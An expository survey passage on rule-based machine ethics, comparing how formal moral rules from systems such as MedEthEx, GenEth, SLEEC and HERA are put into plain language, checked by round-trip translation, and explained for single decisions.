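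The example then adds two facts. The niece sincerely regrets the theft, which reduces the theft's weight as a reason from 3 to 1, and the mother releases the man from his promise, which cancels that reason. Eating now scores 2 and giving scores 4, so he should give the niece the cake. Either fact alone would have produced a tie, at 4 points each after the niece's regret or 2 points each after the mother's release. A reader can understand every reason in words, but needs the arithmetic to see that it takes both facts to change the verdict.

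Alcaraz and colleagues find the weights with a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates natural selection. It starts with ten candidate lists of weights and scores each list by how many training cases it gets right. High-scoring lists are more likely to survive, some lists swap parts with one another, and random changes introduce new values. The program repeats this for 100 generations.

They tested it on artificial cases. A program generated a random network of considerations with hidden weights, then used it to produce 500 cases with five options each, 200 for training and 300 for testing. With 50 considerations, the estimated weights gave the right answer in about 90% of the test cases, and with 100 considerations in well over 80%. Accuracy stayed above 90% even when each training case had a 40% chance of getting a random answer instead of the correct one.

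That result surprised them enough that they tried giving every consideration the same weight, with no learning. Accuracy was still between 62% and 73%, depending on the formula for combining weights, while picking one of the five options at random would be right at most 20% of the time. Knowing which reasons apply, and which facts strengthen or cancel them, was enough to settle most cases. People can describe that structure in words, which helps readability. But the program does not learn it, so ethicists or other experts would have to supply it.

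The correct answers in the experiments were generated from hidden weights, so the program only had to recover weights that were certain to exist. The experiments therefore don't show that real moral judgements have weights behind them. With the original MedEthEx scores and one weight per duty, there would have been no such weights to recover. The model of Alcaraz and colleagues could avoid that problem by treating full autonomy as a reason with its own weight, but an expert would have to think of doing so. Alcaraz and colleagues say that they have not tested the method on real data and that it isn't ready for use.

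Tolerating bad data also has a disadvantage. Because GenEth flags contradictory cases, its user noticed that a patient who does not respond to a reminder differs from one who refuses the medicine. A genetic algorithm would have returned the weights that got the most cases right, without requiring anyone to notice that difference. Alcaraz and colleagues also concede that GenEth produces principles in a logical language, whereas their program produces only numbers.

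### The same verdicts in three forms

MedEthEx's 18 verdicts allow a direct comparison, because clauses, a ranking and weights can all reproduce them.

| Form | Rule |
|---|---|
| Clauses | Try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and there is some harm or a great benefit at stake. Otherwise accept it. |
| Ranking | A fully autonomous refusal outranks any harm and any benefit. Harm and great benefits outrank other refusals, and those outrank small benefits. |
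| Weights | 1.1 × nonmaleficence + 0.6 × beneficence + 1 × autonomy, with a score of +6 for accepting a fully autonomous refusal. |

The weights are the shortest form, though only if the reader already has the table of scores. They can be much shorter than clauses when many considerations matter equally. The rule "Act if at least three of these five reasons apply" can be written with five equal weights and a threshold, while writing it as clauses takes ten clauses with three conditions each, and a ranking of single reasons cannot express it.

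The ranking and the clauses are both easy to put into words. The ranking has the advantage of showing which reasons outweigh others, so a doctor who thinks severe harm should sometimes override a religious refusal can find the line to object to. Its weakness is in handling differences of degree. It works here because someone had already divided benefits into small and great, and finer distinctions would need more lines.

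In the weighted version, a small adjustment can change a moral principle without anyone stating the change. Suppose a hospital committee raises the weight on quality of life from 0.6 to 0.7. Seventeen of the 18 verdicts stay the same, but the total for the man who refuses the antibiotic falls from 0.2 to –0.2, so the healthcare worker should now try to talk him out of his religious objection. To make the same change to the clauses or the ranking, the committee would have to write down that a fully autonomous refusal can be challenged when enough is at stake, so its members could see what they were voting for.

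## Putting a formal rule into plain language

Verbalisation means putting a formal rule into ordinary language. Programmers do it in several ways, such as filling in fixed phrases or asking a language model to write a summary. When a hospital committee approves a moral rule, for example, its members vote on a sentence, but the hospital's computer runs a formula. If the two differ in meaning, the computer doesn't do what the committee approved.

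MedEthEx's rule is short enough to try with each method. For its 18 cases, the four clauses amount to this:

challenge the refusal IF not fully autonomous AND (some harm OR great benefit lost)

In all other cases the healthcare worker accepts the refusal. Because of the brackets, neither harm nor a lost benefit justifies a challenge unless the refusal is less than fully autonomous.

### Fixed templates

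The simplest method replaces each logical symbol with a fixed phrase and each predicate (a property or relation, such as "is red") with a short description. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (Brunello, Geatti and colleagues, 2025) uses such a program. It turns the formula for "Tom likes every cat that is red" into a sentence about any x: "if x is a cat and x is red, then Tom likes x".

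Brunello and colleagues call translation from logic into English relatively straightforward, and a program can indeed do it mechanically, without a language model. But a plain template has no words for brackets. The medical rule comes out as:

> For any patient x, if x's refusal is not fully autonomous and x would suffer some harm or x would lose a great benefit, then the worker should challenge x's refusal.

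Logicians and programmers usually group "and" before "or". On that reading, a great benefit is enough by itself to justify a challenge, even if the refusal is fully autonomous. This reading changes three of the 18 verdicts, including the one for the man who refuses an antibiotic on religious grounds. A better template would insert "and at least one of the following is true" before the two alternatives, but a rule with nested brackets would need another phrase like this for each level.

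GenEth avoids the bracket problem by showing each clause separately. Anderson and Anderson explain that while an ethicist enters cases, the interface displays the current principle in English, with a tab for each clause. Only "and" joins the conditions within a clause, so they need no grouping. However, the faults in GenEth's driving principle come from how its clauses combine, and a person who opens one tab at a time never sees two clauses side by side.

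Some systems store a complete sentence for each rule. Atf and Lewis (2025) do this in *Rule-Based Moral Principles for Explaining Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation*, for a program that supervises a language model. The program labels the model's uncertainty about an answer as low, medium or high, and each label has a stored action and explanation. If uncertainty is high, the program warns the user and recommends consulting a qualified expert.

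Stored sentences read well because a person wrote them, but nothing in the program ensures that they match the rule. Atf and Lewis consider it an advantage that changing a policy requires editing only a few lines. But if someone edits the line for the action and forgets the one for the explanation, users will get a false account of what the program does.

The dressing robot's explanation of its curtain rule leaves out an exception. In the version that Assadi and Inverardi quote, the robot keeps the curtains closed and tells the user that they "cannot be opened while you, the user, are undressed". This was true until someone added an exception for highly distressed users. The robot now opens the curtains for those users even when they are undressed, but it still tells other undressed users that the curtains can't be opened.

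### Controlled English

A controlled language restricts vocabulary and grammar so that a computer can translate every permitted sentence into logic in exactly one way. People write each rule as a sentence and the computer derives the formula from it, so there is no separate explanation to keep up to date.

Attempto Controlled English, which researchers at the University of Zurich developed, settles the grouping of "and" and "or" by convention. "And" binds more tightly, and a comma overrides this order. Roughly in Attempto's style, the medical rule becomes:

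> If the refusal is not autonomous, and it causes some harm or loses a great benefit, the worker challenges it.

The comma here groups the conditions as the brackets do in the formal rule, but few committee members would guess how much depends on it. Without it, some harm would by itself justify a challenge, and six of the 18 verdicts would change, all of them for patients whose refusal is fully autonomous.

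Logical English, a language for logic programs by Robert Kowalski and colleagues, uses indentation instead:

```
the worker should challenge a refusal
if it is not the case that
        the refusal is fully autonomous
and the refusal would cause some harm
        or the refusal would cost the patient a great benefit.
```

This layout is easier to interpret correctly, at least for a short rule.

SLEEC rules are also written in a controlled language. It allows exceptions with "unless" and fallbacks with "otherwise", as *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) explains. Rule writers have to declare their vocabulary before they write any rules. According to Kleijwegt and colleagues, this vocabulary consists of events, such as a robot calling for help, and measures, which are facts the system can look up as a yes or no, a number or a point on a scale. The list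 of measures is useful to a critic because a rule can't depend on any fact missing from it.

Each sentence in a controlled language has only one meaning, but the same rule can be worded in several ways. Two SLEEC rules that look different may therefore require exactly the same behaviour. Programs deal with this by converting the rules into a standard form that contains no exceptions, which is less like the way people talk.

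Writing in a controlled language also takes practice. *Bridging Natural Language and ASP* (Hite, Saud and colleagues, 2025) reviews programs that translate controlled English into answer set programming (the logical language that Dyoub and colleagues used for their customer-service rules) and others that do the reverse. One of the newer systems uses a neural network to convert ordinary English into controlled English first. This makes writing easier, but the network may produce a sentence the author didn't mean, and that sentence will look just as precise as a correct one.

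### Sentences attached to a proof

In two systems for answer set programming, s(CASP) and xclingo, programmers attach pieces of English to the program itself. In s(CASP) they write a sentence pattern for each predicate, such as "accepting the refusal of @ would cause some harm", with a gap for the patient. When the system proves a conclusion, it fills in the patterns in the order of the proof. For the man who denies having cancer, the result might look like this:

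- The worker should challenge the man's refusal, because
  - there is no evidence that his refusal is fully autonomous, and
  - accepting his refusal would cause some harm.

This text explains one decision, but the same patterns can render each clause of the program and so the whole rule.

Unlike the other versions, the phrase "there is no evidence that" conveys that "not" in answer set programming can mean only that the program cannot prove a statement. If nobody has recorded anything about a patient's state of mind, a program written this way will treat his refusal as less than fully autonomous and may instruct the worker to challenge it. "The refusal is not fully autonomous" would wrongly suggest that somebody had checked.

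In xclingo, programmers attach text to individual rules, and the explanation leaves out steps without text. This keeps explanations short, but it lets the programmer decide what the reader sees. In both systems, the structure of the explanation comes from an actual proof, but the wording comes from the programmer. If a programmer attached "the patient is confused" to the condition about autonomy, the result would be a well-structured explanation of why the worker should challenge confused patients.

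### Free rendering by a language model

A language model can also write the whole sentence itself. A free version of the medical rule might be:

> Respect a patient's informed choice, but speak up if the patient may not be deciding freely and could get hurt or miss out on something important.

This version is the most readable and the least accurate. A choice can be well informed and still not be fully autonomous, for instance if a relative has pressured the patient. "May not be deciding freely" also covers cases where it is only doubtful that the patient is deciding freely, and "speak up" could mean much less than trying again to change the patient's mind.

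Language models also tend to translate formulas into statements that make sense. *Large Language Models Meet Symbolic Provers for Logical Reasoning Evaluation* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used this tendency to write logic puzzles. Llama 3.1 70B translated each formula twice, once as a statement about everyone and once about a single character, and kept the general version only if it agreed with common sense. For example, "everyone is either a musician or a poet" is absurd, so the puzzle applies the statement only to a character named Sawyer.

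That is a sensible way to write a puzzle but a bad way to report a moral rule, because readers most need to see the rules that conflict with common sense. Outside MedEthEx's 18 cases, the second clause of its rule can favor an action that is slightly worse than the alternative on every duty. A model biased toward reasonable rules might well reword this clause into a reasonable one, and nobody would notice the fault in the original.

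### How accurately models translate

Most tests ask models to translate English into logic, because a solver (a program that determines whether logical formulas can be true together) can then compare the model's formula with a correct one. Brunello and colleagues tested models on 159 sentences from Stanford logic exercises and 1,565 from the public FOLIO collection. They supplied the predicates, so the models only had to get the logic right. OpenAI's o3-mini produced a formula equivalent to the correct one for 94% of the Stanford sentences and 80% of the FOLIO sentences. The smaller GPT-4o-mini did so for 84% and 73%.

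Brunello and colleagues examined 302 FOLIO sentences on which both OpenAI models were consistently marked wrong, and found that the supposedly correct formula was itself wrong for 93 of them. They also criticise the instructions given to people who checked another collection for allowing either "every" or "some" when a sentence contained neither word, so that "a turtle has a shell and can swim" could become a claim about a single turtle. A moral rule that begins "a patient has the right to" could be mistranslated in the same way.

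Another of their tests is closer to checking a verbalisation. The model received the original sentence and up to nine template sentences. One rendered the original correctly, and each of the others contained a single change, such as "or" for "and". O3-mini picked the correct one in 99% of Stanford cases and 95% of FOLIO cases.

In a harder version, the model had to rank seven candidates, putting the two that were equivalent to the original first and the two that contradicted it last. With template sentences, o3-mini succeeded in 82% of the Stanford cases and 78% of the FOLIO ones, compared with 28% and 39% for GPT-4o-mini. Both models did somewhat better when the candidates were formulas, so putting a formula into template English apparently didn't make it easier for them to interpret.

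A translation can be grammatical and still wrong. In *NL2Logic*, Putra, Basuki and colleagues (2026) tested small open models of up to 27 billion parameters. Using their method, most of the models wrote grammatically valid formulas for over 90% of the sentences. But when a solver used these formulas to check whether a conclusion followed, it got only 26% to 41% of the problems right in two collections, where guessing among the three possible answers would have been right about a third of the time. One bad formula can spoil a whole problem, so accuracy per sentence was presumably higher. On another collection, a few of the models led to the right answer in about 90% of the problems.

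The models often put "not" in the wrong place. For example, they sometimes applied the first "not" in "Alice is not a student and does not like coffee" to the whole sentence. With this mistake, the medical rule becomes NOT (fully autonomous AND (some harm OR great benefit lost)), and the worker would also challenge the four refusals with the least at stake, two of which are fully autonomous.

Tests of translation from logic to English are less common. In *FOL2NS*, Jia (2026) trained T5, a small, old model, to put formulas into words. Nearly all of its sentences were fluent, but fewer than half preserved the full logical structure, and it often turned "either one or the other but not both" into a plain "or".

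Even the example Jia uses to present the method contains an error. The formula implies that no chef both lives in the zone and is thoughtful. The English sentence is about a chef who "neither lives in the zone nor is thoughtful", which is a much stronger claim. Current models are far better than T5, but this sort of mistake is easy to miss in any translation because the sentence sounds fine.

### MedEthEx's summary, tested

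Researchers also summarise their own systems' rules, and two of these summaries are short enough to check by hand. In Anderson and colleagues' summary of MedEthEx's rule, a healthcare worker should challenge a decision that isn't fully autonomous if there is "either any violation of nonmaleficence or a severe violation of beneficence".

The summary matches the clauses in all 18 cases. Under it, the worker should challenge exactly the seven refusals for which the clauses make trying again preferable. The summary doesn't mention when to accept a refusal, so readers have to work out the other 11 verdicts, but most will get them right.

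Outside the 18 cases, the clauses can contradict each other. Suppose a doctor has to choose between two drugs that the patient is equally willing to take. One is slightly safer, and the other would do far more for the patient's quality of life. The differentials for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy might be (1, –4, 0) for the safer drug and (–1, 4, 0) for the other. The safer drug is preferable under the clause "nonmaleficence ≥ 1 and autonomy ≥ –2", and the other is preferable under the clause "beneficence ≥ 3 and autonomy ≥ –2". MedEthEx outputs an action if it is preferable to the alternative, and here both drugs meet that condition.

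Each of the three differentials can take nine values, from –4 to 4, which gives 729 combinations. In 151 of them, about a fifth, each action counts as preferable to the other.

Anderson and colleagues limit their summary to the dilemma of a patient who refuses treatment, so it isn't wrong about the two drugs. But they also planned to test whether the learned rule works in other dilemmas with the same three duties. The summary doesn't show that the rule gives two answers. A reader would probably expect the rule to favour the safer drug, since any harm justifies a challenge, while a loss of benefit must be large to justify one.

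### GenEth's summary, tested

GenEth's driving principle has five clauses. Anderson and Anderson restate it "less formally": staying in one's lane is important, collisions and harm to people should be avoided, and speeding should be prevented unless it may be an attempt to save a life.

The summary lists aims but doesn't say what should happen when they conflict, which is what the formal principle is meant to settle. For example, when a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a child, the principle produces a tie, even if taking control is better by only 2 on staying in lane and worse by 4 on preventing harm. But almost anyone who read the summary would assume that preventing serious harm matters more than staying in lane.

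The exception for saving a life is also weaker than it sounds. When a driver speeds to take a passenger to hospital, the principle makes it preferable to leave the driver in control, as the summary suggests. But if the same driver also weaves in and out of the lane, as a driver does in another training case, the clause about lanes makes it preferable to take control, while the clause about harm still makes it preferable not to. The result is again a tie, even though the driver may still be saving a life.

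The summary also omits one of the five duties, respect for the driver's autonomy. This duty appears in the rule's longest clause, and it alone decides the first training case, in which the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object. Someone who had only the summary could not tell why the system should ever leave a competent driver alone.

Anderson and Anderson present GenEth's summary sentence as an informal account of some important considerations. It serves that purpose, but it becomes a problem if a regulator treats it as the rule. The sentence gives no verdicts in the difficult cases, so no single case can prove it wrong, whereas MedEthEx's summary gives definite verdicts that a person can compare with the system's.

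### What the words leave out

Even a summary with the right logical structure has to put numbers into words. MedEthEx's fourth clause requires a beneficence differential of at least 3, which the summary describes as "a severe violation of beneficence". The scoring guide uses milder terms. An action gets –2 for beneficence if the alternative would probably have improved the patient's quality of life significantly. The man who refuses surgery for the growth on his face meets this condition, but a reader who took "severe" to mean something like permanent disability would accept his refusal.

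Names can mislead even when no number is involved. "Violation of nonmaleficence" sounds as if the worker has injured somebody, but in MedEthEx it includes letting a disease take its course when treatment could have prevented the harm. In Atf and Lewis's program, "high uncertainty" depends on surface signs, such as how much a language model's answers vary when it is asked the same question several times. A model that repeats the same false answer in confident wording could be labeled "low". The program would work equally well if a predicate were named "feature 17", because readers supply all the associations that make "uncertainty" or "harm" easy to understand.

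Some words have no exact boundary. "Highly distressed" is vague, because there is no obvious point at which distress becomes high. "Undressed" seems clearer, but it is uncertain whether it includes a user in a dressing gown, or one who has taken off only a shirt. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann used the term "open texture" for the way a word can be clear in every ordinary case and still leave unexpected cases undecided. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's well-known example is a rule against vehicles in a park, which plainly excludes cars but may or may not exclude roller skates.

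A judge or a carer can decide borderline cases as they come up, but a robot needs a yes or a no, usually from a sensor and a threshold that an engineer chose. This makes the formal rule more definite than the plain-language sentence, and the two match only if the reader's idea of "undressed" agrees with the output of the robot's image classifier. The wording "if the classifier's score for *undressed* exceeds 0.8" would be exact, but a carer couldn't tell from it what will happen to someone in a dressing gown. Pictures of borderline users, with the robot's decision on each, would probably help more than either wording.

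### Translating the sentence back into logic

Errors in the logical structure have a better remedy, which is to have someone who hasn't seen the original formula, or a separate run of a language model, translate the English sentence back into logic. A solver then searches for a case in which the two formulas give different verdicts. If no such case exists, the formulas are equivalent.

For the template version of the medical rule, a translator who grouped "and" first would produce:

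(not fully autonomous AND some harm) OR great benefit lost

The solver would show that the two formulas give different results when a patient's fully autonomous refusal means losing a great benefit. An ethicist who can't read either formula can still understand this case and see what is wrong with the sentence.

The solver needs a definition of which cases are possible. If it can use any differentials from –4 to 4, it will find faults in MedEthEx's clauses that can't arise when a patient refuses treatment. But limiting it to the 18 cases means it will find no faults, and nobody will learn about the two drugs. The solver also needs rules for how the predicates are related, or it may return a patient who faces severe harm but no harm. People will stop looking at the cases it returns if too many are impossible.

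*Autonomous Evaluation of LLMs for Truth Maintenance and Reasoning Tasks* (2024) tests language models with round trips of this kind. It defines a model as maintaining truth if the model can translate any formula into English and back, any number of times, and always end with an equivalent formula. This test suits rule-based ethics well because the formula in the machine is the authoritative version and the English sentence has to match it.

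The English text of a law is the authoritative version, so the round trip starts there. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) tried this on 150 traffic rules and 77 hunting and fishing rules from Texas. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 each translated a rule into logic, the logic into English, and the new English into logic again. A solver then compared the two formulas.

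| Model | Traffic rules that matched | Wildlife rules that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 62.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 67.1% |

When there is a mismatch, at least one of the three translations is wrong, but it isn't clear which. Amrollahi and colleagues therefore had a model find the first faulty step, redid the translation from there, and repeated this up to three times. The match rate rose highest, to 90.7% and 94.7%, when GPT-5.2 translated and Claude looked for the errors.

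Across the experiments, no repair method worked on 26 of the rules. Some needed a predicate that the vocabulary lacked. In others, the models grouped "and" and "or" differently each time, turned an exception into its opposite, or left out how a numerical threshold depended on another variable. Moral rules for machines consist largely of exceptions, thresholds and combined conditions, so they are likely to cause the same problems.

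A match is not proof either. If a model drops a condition from a law in the first translation, every later step can be correct and the two formulas will agree with each other but not with the law. Amrollahi and colleagues used another language model to compare the original English with the new English, and it still found signs of a changed meaning in about 16% of the rules that had matched. (They warn that this comparison is itself unreliable on legal text.)

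Starting from the formula removes this danger, because a condition missing from the sentence will normally be missing from the new formula too, and the solver will detect the difference. But two errors can still cancel out. Suppose a model writes "A unless B" for a formula that means "A if and only if not B", and then gives "unless" that same meaning when translating the sentence back into a formula. The formulas match, but a person who takes "unless" in the weaker sense of the SLEEC rules will misunderstand the sentence. Using a different model to translate the sentence back makes this less likely, though models trained on similar text may interpret the word in the same way.

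The solver also cannot check whether the words describe what the program measures. Amrollahi and colleagues noticed that the models tended to copy predicate names into their English sentences. If "harm" appears in both the sentence and the vocabulary, a translator will match the two correctly, even if the program measures something else under that name.

In *FOL-Proof*, Clark and Katz (2026) check translations with a program that uses a detailed, hand-written grammar of English instead of a second model. The program lists the possible readings of a sentence and turns each into a formula. "Every student read a book", for example, can mean that they all read the same book or that each read some book or other. The moral rule "every refusal needs the approval of an ethicist" is ambiguous in the same way, because it could mean that the same ethicist must approve every refusal. Clark and Katz cite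 an audit that found more than one legitimate reading in up to 48% of sentences from tests of this kind of translation.

FOL-Proof accepts a language model's formula if it is equivalent to at least one reading. It rejects the formula only if it has found every reading and none matches. Otherwise it gives no verdict. When Clark and Katz used it to filter translations for reasoning problems, every answer the system gave was correct. Models repaired 4.8% of faulty translations without FOL-Proof's feedback, 22.8% with it, and 62.6% when also given the closest correct reading. Its logic has no arithmetic, so a condition such as "beneficence ≥ 3" would first have to be rewritten as a simple predicate.

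FOL-Proof's test is also too lenient for checking a verbalisation. One matching reading is enough to show that a formula fairly translates a sentence, but a committee member may settle on any reading, so a sentence is safe only if every reading matches the rule. The template version of the medical rule should pass FOL-Proof's test, because one of its readings is exactly right. It fails the stricter test of matching on every reading, because under the other reading the worker should argue with the man who refuses the antibiotic.

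## Explaining a single decision instead of the whole rule

Although a committee that approves a moral rule needs to see all of it, someone asking about a single decision needs only the reason for that decision, which can be short even when the rule is long. In a rule made of clauses joined by "or", meeting the conditions of one clause is enough for the verdict. If a daughter wants to know why the healthcare worker came back to argue with her father, and his case meets one clause out of two hundred, she needs to read only that clause.

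Explaining why the worker accepts a refusal is harder, because that happens only when none of the clauses applies. Going through all two hundred would be impractical, but one fact may rule out many clauses at once. In MedEthEx's rule, no clause for a challenge applies to a fully autonomous refusal, so the refusal's full autonomy is enough to explain why the worker accepts it.

### Sufficient and necessary reasons

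HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents) is a software library that stores ethical principles as logical formulas. A programmer describes a situation by listing the possible actions, what each one causes, what the agent intends, and how good or bad each action and consequence is. HERA then checks whether an action satisfies a principle's formula. Lindner and Möllney (2019), in *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*, added a component that gives reasons for the verdict.

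A sufficient reason is a set of facts that settles the verdict whatever else is true, but would no longer settle it if any of those facts were removed. A necessary reason is something that has to change before the verdict can change. The man who refuses surgery for the growth on his face is not making a fully autonomous decision, and he would lose a great benefit. Together, these two facts are sufficient for the worker to challenge his refusal. Each is also necessary, since the worker would accept the refusal if it were fully autonomous or if the man would lose only a small benefit.

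If the growth will also do him some harm, the lack of autonomy and the harm together form a second sufficient reason, so the lost benefit is no longer necessary for the verdict. The verdict would be reversed only if his refusal were fully autonomous, or if both the harm and the great benefit disappeared.

Lindner and Möllney use a trolley problem as their example. A runaway tram will kill one person unless a bystander pulls a lever, which would send it down a second track and kill somebody else. HERA's do-no-harm principle permits an action if it causes nothing bad. The formula for whether the bystander may refrain from pulling the lever covers four possible consequences, the death and the survival of each person. For each consequence, it requires that if the consequence is bad, refraining does not cause it. Reporting the whole formula would take eight statements.

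One sufficient reason contains only two statements, that refraining does not cause the first person's death and that the second person's survival is not bad. The second statement is true, but nobody would mention it. Lindner and Möllney therefore also look for a necessary reason that forms part of a sufficient one, which leaves only the first statement.

That is a good short explanation, but it is true only because of a modeling choice. The researchers leave refraining out of HERA's causal equations, so in its models refraining never causes anything. Someone who thinks a bystander can share in causing a death by letting it happen would dispute this choice, but the explanation doesn't mention it.

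A listener also needs to know the principle to understand a short reason. In *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, Lindner and Bentzen (2018) program HERA with Immanuel Kant's rule against treating anyone merely as a means, and give two definitions of "means". A person is a means under the first if what happens to them helps to achieve the goal, and under the second if a direct consequence of the action affects them. Suppose the bystander pulls the lever to save five people, and one person on the other track dies. That person is not a means under the first definition, because the rescue would have worked even if he had survived, but he is under the second. HERA could therefore permit pulling the lever because it treats nobody merely as a means, or forbid it because it treats someone merely as a means, and a listener who heard either reason would not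 know which definition HERA had used.

A reason can be correct but inappropriate for the situation. Lindner and Möllney borrow an example from the philosopher Michael Stocker about visiting a friend in hospital. "I visit you, because visiting is not bad" would accurately report HERA's reasoning, but the friend would hope to hear something about care.

### A plan with two bad actions

Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, extend the method to plans, which are sequences of actions. They work through an abstract plan with one good action and two bad ones. To make it concrete, suppose a care robot plans to cook a man's dinner, lie to him about his test results and read his private letters. The principle is deontological, which here means that a plan is permissible if none of its actions is bad in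 itself:

NOT bad(cooking) AND NOT bad(lying) AND NOT bad(reading letters)

The program first finds the smallest sets of facts that would make this formula false. There are three, each consisting of the fact that one action is bad. It discards the one about cooking, because cooking isn't bad, and the other two are the sufficient reasons why the plan is impermissible. Then it looks for the smallest set that includes at least one fact from each sufficient reason. That set contains the facts that lying is bad and that reading the letters is bad, both of which would have to change for the plan to be permissible.

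| Action removed from the plan | Bad actions left | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| none | lying, reading letters | impermissible |
| lying | reading letters | impermissible |
| reading letters | lying | impermissible |
| both | none | permissible |

Suppose a plan includes a lie and another bad action, and either is enough to make it impermissible. "The plan is impermissible because lying is bad" is then true, but a programmer who removed the lie in response would still have an impermissible plan. Lindner and Möllney's single-statement explanation can't be given here because neither bad action is necessary for the verdict. They found the same problem in a case where pulling a lever kills two people and either death is enough to forbid pulling it.

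### The eldercare robot's warning

Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, explain the decisions of a robot that looks after an elderly person. The robot has ten yes-or-no perceptions, such as whether its battery is low and whether the patient has refused medication. It chooses among six actions: charging its battery, reminding the patient about medication, engaging a patient who has not moved for a while, warning the patient that it will notify an overseer, notifying the overseer, and waiting for a task. It has seven duties:

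- honour commitments
- stay ready for work
- minimise harm to the patient
- do the patient good
- minimise non-interaction
- respect the patient's autonomy
- prevent persistent immobility

A decision tree built from an ethicist's examples converts the perceptions into a score for each action on each duty. A rule learned with GenEth then ranks the actions. The rule has ten clauses, each with seven lower bounds, so printing it in full produces a table of 70 numbers.

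In the main example it is time for the patient's medicine, the robot has reminded him, he has refused, and the battery is full. Reminding him again or engaging him would satisfy no duty. The other four actions differ on four duties:

| Action | Readiness | Preventing harm | Doing good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| charge | 1 | –1 | –1 | 0 |
| warn | 0 | 1 | –1 | –1 |
| notify | 0 | 1 | –1 | –2 |
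| wait for a task | –1 | –1 | 1 | 0 |

Liao and colleagues represent this as a set of competing arguments, using assumption-based argumentation. Each of the four actions has an argument for it, which assumes that the action's effects on the duties are acceptable. If a clause makes one action preferable to another, that clause and the first action's effects together attack the argument for the second. An argument survives if nothing attacks it, or if other surviving arguments defeat all its attackers. Here warning, notifying and waiting all attack charging. Warning and notifying attack waiting, and warning attacks notifying. Nothing attacks warning, so the robot warns the patient.

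Liao and colleagues explain that preventing harm to the patient overrides the duties to do him good and respect his autonomy, both of which the warning slightly violates. The patient's daughter could understand this explanation without seeing any of the 70 numbers.

The explanation would mislead her, however, if she wondered why the robot hadn't called the overseer. Notifying the overseer prevents exactly as much harm as warning the patient, but does more damage to his autonomy (–2 instead of –1). Autonomy is the only reason the robot warns the patient first instead of reporting him, even though harm outweighs autonomy in the explanation.

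The same method can explain what the robot believes. In another example, its sensors report that the battery is both low and full, and that something is wrong with the battery. Under one of its rules, a "full" reading overrides a "low" reading only if the battery is working normally. That rule doesn't apply here, so the "low" reading still counts, and the robot can give that reading as its reason for believing that the battery is low.

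Liao and colleagues did not test these explanations on users. They argue that some people can follow a chain of logical deductions but others never will, and that arguments may work better.

### "Why A rather than B?"

The daughter's question about the overseer is contrastive, meaning it asks why one thing happened rather than another. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) quotes the psychologist Denis Hilton's view that every "why" question "has an implicit *rather than* built into it". A contrastive explanation gives only the difference between the two options.

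Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans*, sketched such a system, using an example from the film *Robot & Frank*. A care robot has the goal of getting Frank, an elderly man who has grown fond of it, to exercise. It can beg him, or it can lie that it will be decommissioned unless he stays healthy. When asked to compare the two plans, the program returns the explanation that lying is impermissible because it is bad, whereas begging is permissible because it is not bad.

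The 2022 system explains a decision in several steps. In an example from Krarup and colleagues, a railway conductor uses a planning program that follows the do-no-harm principle. A train is heading for five people, and pulling a lever would divert it so that it kills one person instead. The program recommends leaving the lever alone, and the conductor asks why it recommends this rather than pulling the lever.

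1. The program turns the question into a constraint, that the plan must include pulling the lever.
2. It looks for a plan that meets this constraint and the do-no-harm principle. None exists, so it drops the principle and finds a plan that meets the constraint alone.
3. It works out the necessary reasons for its verdict on each plan.
4. It combines them into one answer. Refraining is permissible because the man does not cause the five deaths, and pulling is impermissible because he would cause the one.

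The conductor, still unhappy, asks the program again, this time using utilitarianism, which requires the best available outcome. The program now classifies pulling the lever as permissible because saving five lives is better than saving one, and the conductor pulls it.

This second answer oddly justifies refraining by the do-no-harm principle and pulling by utilitarianism. Both therefore seem permissible, and the answer omits that utilitarianism forbids refraining. Krarup and colleagues intend users to keep asking questions until they understand the plan or find one that meets their own moral standards. The second aim goes beyond explanation, because it lets users replace the program's principle with one they find more agreeable. This is close to what Anderson and colleagues feared people would do with Ross's unranked duties.

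### The trolley and the bridge

Krarup and colleagues also tested whether people learn anything about a robot's principle from its explanation of a single decision. They recruited 300 people online and excluded those who took less than 3 minutes or more than 30, which left 245. The average age was 27, and about two thirds were men.

Participants read the trolley problem with five people on one track and one on the other, followed by a robot's judgement about pulling the lever. Each participant saw one of six versions of this judgement, a contrastive and a non-contrastive one for each of three principles. The non-contrastive versions covered pulling the lever, and the contrastive versions added a verdict and a reason for refraining. About 40 people read each version.

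Participants then read the bridge dilemma, in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge to his death. They were told to set aside their own moral views and rate how likely the robot was to reach each of four judgements: that pushing is ethical, that refraining is ethical, that both are, and that neither is.

| Principle | Robot's reason about the lever | What follows for the bridge |
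|---|---|---|
| Deontology | pulling a lever is not inherently bad, so it is permissible | refrain, if pushing a man is inherently bad |
| Utilitarianism | five saved lives are better than one, so pulling is permissible | push |
| Do no harm | pulling causes a death, so it is impermissible | refrain |

The explanations clearly affected participants' predictions. Those who read the deontological or do-no-harm explanations thought the robot less likely to approve of pushing, and more likely to approve of refraining, than those who read the utilitarian ones. These differences were significant for both contrastive and non-contrastive versions. The deontological result is especially good evidence, because the deontological and utilitarian robots had both approved of pulling the lever, so participants must have based their different predictions on the reasons given.

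The deontological robot's explanation didn't mention pushing people, so readers also had to assume that the robot counts pushing a man off a bridge as inherently bad. Most people would assume this, but it depends on the values someone entered into the program. The explanation would have been just as true of a robot whose programmer had marked pushing as neutral, even though that robot would have judged pushing permissible.

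The contrastive versions had no statistically significant advantage, but Krarup and colleagues point to two differences that came close to significance. Readers of the contrastive do-no-harm explanation were more inclined to predict, correctly, that the robot would approve of refraining (p = 0.065). Only their version had mentioned that refraining is permissible. Readers of the contrastive deontological explanation were more convinced that the robot would approve of neither option (p = 0.07), which is wrong because the robot's principle permits refraining. Their version had an extra sentence stating that doing nothing is not inherently bad, and if the difference is real, that sentence made their understanding worse.

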